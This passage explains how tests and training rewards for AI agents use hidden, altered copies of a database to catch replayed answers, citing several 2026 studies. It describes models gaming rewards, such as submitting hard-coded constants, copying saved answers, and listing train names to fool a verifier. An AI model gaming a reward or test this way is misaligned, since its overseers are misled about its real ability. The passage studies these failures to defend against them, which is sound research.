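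The tester can separate the two by testing every combination of the changes. Ana's task then has four versions, which pair the original or changed data with the original names or synonyms. An agent that fails only when the data changes has trouble with the changed data. One that fails whenever the names change depends on the original interface, and its trajectory will contain calls to names that no longer exist. If an agent fails only when both change, the two difficulties may be adding up, and the better next run is the one with the handed-over orders.

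## Training agents on changed states

The state changes that expose a replayed solution can also be used in training to keep an agent from learning one. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the score is based on a single state, an answer that happens to be right there scores as high as a correct method. One remedy is to run the agent's solution on altered copies of the state that the agent never sees, and to reward it only if it gives the right result on those too.

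This is easy if the agent submits a procedure, such as a database query, because software can rerun it on each copy. An agent that refunds Ana's order submits no procedure to rerun. To train it the same way, developers have to run the agent itself on each changed state and score each run against that state's correct outcome.

### Recovering a procedure from its result

*EnvLunch* uses hidden copies in a warm-up stage before ordinary training on labelled tasks. The warm-up needs no written questions, because software makes the tasks from the databases in four steps:

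1. It chains together random operations, such as filtering rows, joining tables and grouping, and checks that the resulting procedure runs.
2. It runs the procedure and gives the agent the database and the result, but not the procedure.
3. The agent explores the database with SQL or Python and submits its own procedure for producing that result.
4. The software runs both procedures on the hidden copies and compares their results.

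The tasks don't have to be useful. One pairs baseball players' batting and fielding records and counts the pairs for each number of fielding errors.

In the shop, the hidden procedure might average Ana's delivered orders, which gives $113.33. An agent could submit a query that always returns 113.33, and it would match the result on the original database. On a copy without #1058, the average is $100, but the agent's query still returns $113.33.

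As mentioned earlier, each copy lacks 30% of the rows in larger tables and the records linked to them. Only the copies for Python tasks also have rescaled measurements. The software makes two copies for an SQL task and three for a Python task. The reward is

R = (1 + 0.5 (1 − t/t_max)) × min(m₁, …, m_K)

Here m₁ to m_K measure how well the two results agree on each of the K copies, from 0 to 1. The first factor favours short attempts, where t is the number of turns the agent used and t_max is the maximum. For example, if the agent takes 8 of 16 turns and its result agrees fully on one copy but only 0.6 on the other, its reward is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. Because the formula takes the worst agreement, a lucky match on one copy can't make up for a failure on another.

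To find out what the copies contribute, the researchers also trained without them and tested on 208 warm-up tasks that they had held out:

| Training | Accuracy on held-out warm-up tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1 |
| Warm-up without hidden copies | 16.8 |
| Warm-up with hidden copies | 46.1 |

Without the copies, the agent stopped querying the database and every procedure it submitted was a hard-coded constant, so training on the flawed reward was worse than no training.

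### Gains on later tasks

The researchers then trained the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 on labelled tasks from other benchmarks, with and without the warm-up. The warm-up raised accuracy by an average of 9.6 points for the smaller model and 9.3 for the larger across six data-analysis benchmarks and a range of training-set sizes. Models without it typically needed 8 to 32 times as many labelled examples to match the warmed-up models' accuracy at the smallest training size, and on one benchmark they never matched it.

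Exposure to more databases doesn't by itself explain the benefit. Training on text about the same tables lowered later scores, and so did imitating successful warm-up attempts. Reinforcement learning on questions the model wrote about the same databases helped the smaller model by 5 to 6 points, but changed the larger model's score by between −4.0 and +1.6 points.

The comparison without hidden copies covers only warm-up tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the later gain depends on the hidden copies. The gains were also smaller outside data analysis, averaging 5.5 points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller over seven other benchmarks. AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, is the closest of these to Ana's refund. The smaller model gained only 0.4 points there, while the larger gained 5.7 points, or about three of the 57 test tasks.

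None of these benchmarks pairs an original state with a changed one, so the gains show faster learning rather than more reliable reading of the data. A separate experiment comes closer to measuring reading. It uses 64 versions of a sales table that differ only in how they write names, for example "MLB" for the town of Marlborough. The right answer is the same in all of them, but a model has to inspect the table to find the right rows. After each action, the researchers counted the versions still consistent with what the model had seen. The warmed-up models ruled out versions faster than the models without warm-up.

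### Wrong solutions that agree on every copy

Hidden copies catch a mistake only if the mistake changes the result on at least one copy. Suppose an agent has to write a query for Ana's most recent delivered order above $100. One hidden copy is missing #1058 and another is missing #1063. The last column of the table shows a different kind of copy, with all amounts multiplied by 1.3.

| Query | Original | #1058 deleted | #1063 deleted | Amounts × 1.3 |
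|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct order* | *#1058* | *#1041* | *#1058* | *#1063* |
| Always return #1058 | #1058 | #1058, caught | #1058, missed | #1058, caught |
| Largest delivered order above $100 | #1058 | #1041, missed | #1058, missed | #1058, caught |
| Newest order above $100 not in transit | #1058 | #1041, missed | #1058, missed | #1063, missed |

The query for the largest order is wrong but returns the same result as the correct one on both copies with deleted rows. More deletions wouldn't expose the error, because Ana has two delivered orders above $100 and the newer one is also the larger, whichever other rows are deleted. Multiplying the amounts does expose it, because that raises #1063 above $100. Neither change exposes the error in the "not in transit" query, because neither creates a cancelled order.

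Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, measured how many wrong queries pass. In one case, the agent had to count the distinct customers who had bought a grocery product in 2025, but it counted orders. Each buyer had placed one order in the original database, so both counts were 10. On a hidden copy, the right answer was 12 and the agent's query returned 15.

They scored three sets of queries on an artificial shop database: 1,814 with realistic bugs, 2,839 deliberate cheats (such as returning a constant), and 2,847 correct ones. The stricter reward also required a match on two randomly chosen copies of the database, one with an edit that changed the right answer and one with an edit that didn't.

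| | Original database only | With two hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy queries rewarded in full | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Cheats rewarded in full | 54.1% | 1.9% |
| Correct queries rejected | 0% | 0% |

The copies stopped nearly all the cheats, but more than half of the buggy queries that had passed before still passed. One type of bug, counting all customers, passed 40.0% of the time with or without the copies because the random edits didn't affect it. The cheats that still passed all used specific record numbers that the copy had kept.

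Choosing the copies carefully helped much more, with only 1.5% of the buggy queries passing when Rai and colleagues used the list of known bugs to select up to three copies per question. That figure is optimistic because developers don't normally know the bugs in advance, but they can generate likely ones, as Zhong and colleagues did for their distilled test suites. A larger database can't replace the copies, because when one database held 150 customers, as many as the original and two copies combined, only 7.8% of the buggy queries passed but so did every constant and every hard-coded record number.

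### When a stricter reward changes what the model learns

A reward that is harder to cheat doesn't always train a better agent. Rai and colleagues trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model three times with each reward. The hidden-copy reward was the share of copies a query matched, so a query could earn partial credit. They then tested the models on new questions, checking each answer on four extra databases. Models trained with hidden copies answered 8.4% of questions correctly, compared with 11.7% for those trained on the original database alone and 9.4% for the starting model. Across the three pairs of runs, hidden copies changed accuracy by −3.7, +1.2 and −7.2 points, so the experiment doesn't show that they do harm either.

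The likely reason is that the two rewards seldom disagreed. Only 5% to 8% of the queries that passed on the original database failed on a copy, so the training signal was almost the same either way. In *EnvLunch*, by contrast, the agent can always copy the result from the task, and this earns full marks when there are no hidden copies.

Another of Rai and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They added a table of saved answers to each database and taught the starting model to use it sometimes, which it did in 16.9% of test attempts. Reinforcement learning cut this to 2.1% with the single-database reward and 1.5% with hidden copies. Under the single-database reward, attempts that copied a saved answer earned an average of 0.65, against 0.88 for other attempts, so even this weaker reward favoured not copying.

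Lucky passes are more common in other training setups. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), a program that looks for differences between queries refuted an average of 32.8% of the rewarded queries over 300 training steps.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reward can teach a model to cheat. The model receives descriptions of trains and has to find a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the rest, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". It can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, changing only the reward. One reward checked the answer on the original trains, and the other checked it on the same trains with new names.

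With the original train names, cheating appeared around step 250. By the end, the model's reward was about 3.5 points higher, out of a maximum of 10, than its answers would have earned on the renamed trains. With the renamed trains, the difference stayed near zero throughout. The evidence covers only one kind of puzzle and one run per reward.

Renaming the trains is a no-change edit, because the correct rule stays the same. It catches the cheat here because the cheat depends on names, just as a replay in the shop depends on order numbers. It would not catch a wrong rule that happens to fit the original trains, such as "eastbound trains have a short car", because that rule would also fit the renamed trains.

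### Training with fewer records

Deleting data is a convenient way to make a hidden copy, but an agent that always works with sparse data may learn less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, tested this in MobileGym, a set of simulated phone apps. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model that works from screenshots. In 78 of the 192 task templates, they removed records that the task didn't need, such as unrelated alarms or messages. They then tested every model in the full environment.

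| Unrelated records kept per list | Success halfway through training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43.44% | 51.61% |
| At most two | 48.82% | 49.68% |
| At most one | 46.88% | 47.31% |
| None | 45.59% | 47.96% |

Training on shorter lists helped at first, but by the end it gave worse results than training on full lists. The gap was on templates the model had practised, where it solved 180 of 396 test tasks after training with no unrelated records and 198 after training with all of them. On unfamiliar templates the two were about equal. Wang and colleagues note that the model trained on short lists is given full lists only in the test. In the shop, an agent that has practised only on accounts with a single order has had no reason to check the date or the amount. This is moderate evidence, because the overall gap is 17 successes in 465 attempts and the study covers one model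 and one simulator.

For conditional requests, the researchers kept the records for both branches, not just those used in the shortest solution. Suppose the request is "If #1070 has arrived, refund it. Otherwise refund #1058." If the filter had kept only #1058, the agent could have succeeded without checking the condition. That would have changed the task, and the filter was meant to change only the amount of unrelated data.

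They also tried rewarding only runs that followed one reference path, and success fell to 41.08%. In one batch of attempts to delete an alarm, six used the alarm's edit screen and succeeded, but training made the agent less likely to take that route because the reference used a long press. A reward should therefore compare results and accept any route to them.

### Earlier experience with edited text

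Language researchers had already trained models on *counterfactually augmented data*, which combines ordinary examples with versions that people have edited slightly so that a different label is correct. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) used such data for a task where a model decides how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis.

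A model given only the hypothesis got 69% right on the standard test, so the hypotheses contained strong accidental cues. In the edited data, some pairs had the same hypothesis but different labels because the premise had changed, which is like keeping Ana's request and changing her orders. After training on the original and edited data together, the hypothesis-only model scored 44%.

Models that saw both sentences did much better on edited tests if they had trained on edited examples:

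| Training examples | Accuracy on original tests | Accuracy on edited tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on 8,300 mixed examples led to better results on the edited tests than training on 500,000 ordinary ones. But the edited tests resembled the edited training examples, so the gain could partly reflect familiarity with that kind of edit.

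*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), a follow-up study, tested the same kind of data on other datasets. Edited examples helped, but no more than a similar number of new ordinary ones, and they sometimes made models less robust on deliberately difficult examples. The improvement went along with a greater variety of word sequences, which may partly explain the weak results, since a lightly edited sentence repeats most of the original. The researchers saw no obvious value in paying crowdworkers to write such edits for training, but still considered them useful for tests.

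Later results were more favourable. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained models to detect sentiment, sexism and hate speech, replacing some original examples with the same number of edited ones. Scores for BERT, a standard language model of the time, fell by 3 to 5 points on text from the same source as the training data and rose by 2 to 10 points on text from other sources. Edits to the words that determine the label, such as a gender word in a sexist sentence, helped more than general changes such as adding "not". Howard and colleagues allowed larger and more varied edits, and in some settings their generated examples worked better than ones written by people.

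### Testing on edits used in training

Sen and colleagues left edited examples out of their test sets because models trained on such examples tend to do well on them, which would have inflated the results. The same problem applies to agents. Suppose developers train an agent on thousands of shops in which one order's price has changed. If it then gets 95% of new price-change pairs right, it has learned to handle price changes, but the score is no longer strong evidence of how it would handle a cancelled order or a new approval limit. This differs from memorizing a published set of variants, because every test state can be new and still follow a familiar pattern.

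The tester should hold out whole kinds of edit from training. An agent trained on price changes and cancellations could be tested on a second customer called Ana, or on a refund that a colleague makes during the run. Rai and colleagues took a similar precaution by making their test copies of the database with a different program and taking the test questions from templates that the model had not trained on. But those copies caught only 54 of 103 buggy queries that had passed on the original database, so using a different program doesn't guarantee a strict test.

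An agent's failure on an edit it trained on is still informative, because the agent had a chance to learn that edit. To interpret a success, the tester needs to know which edits the developers used in training.
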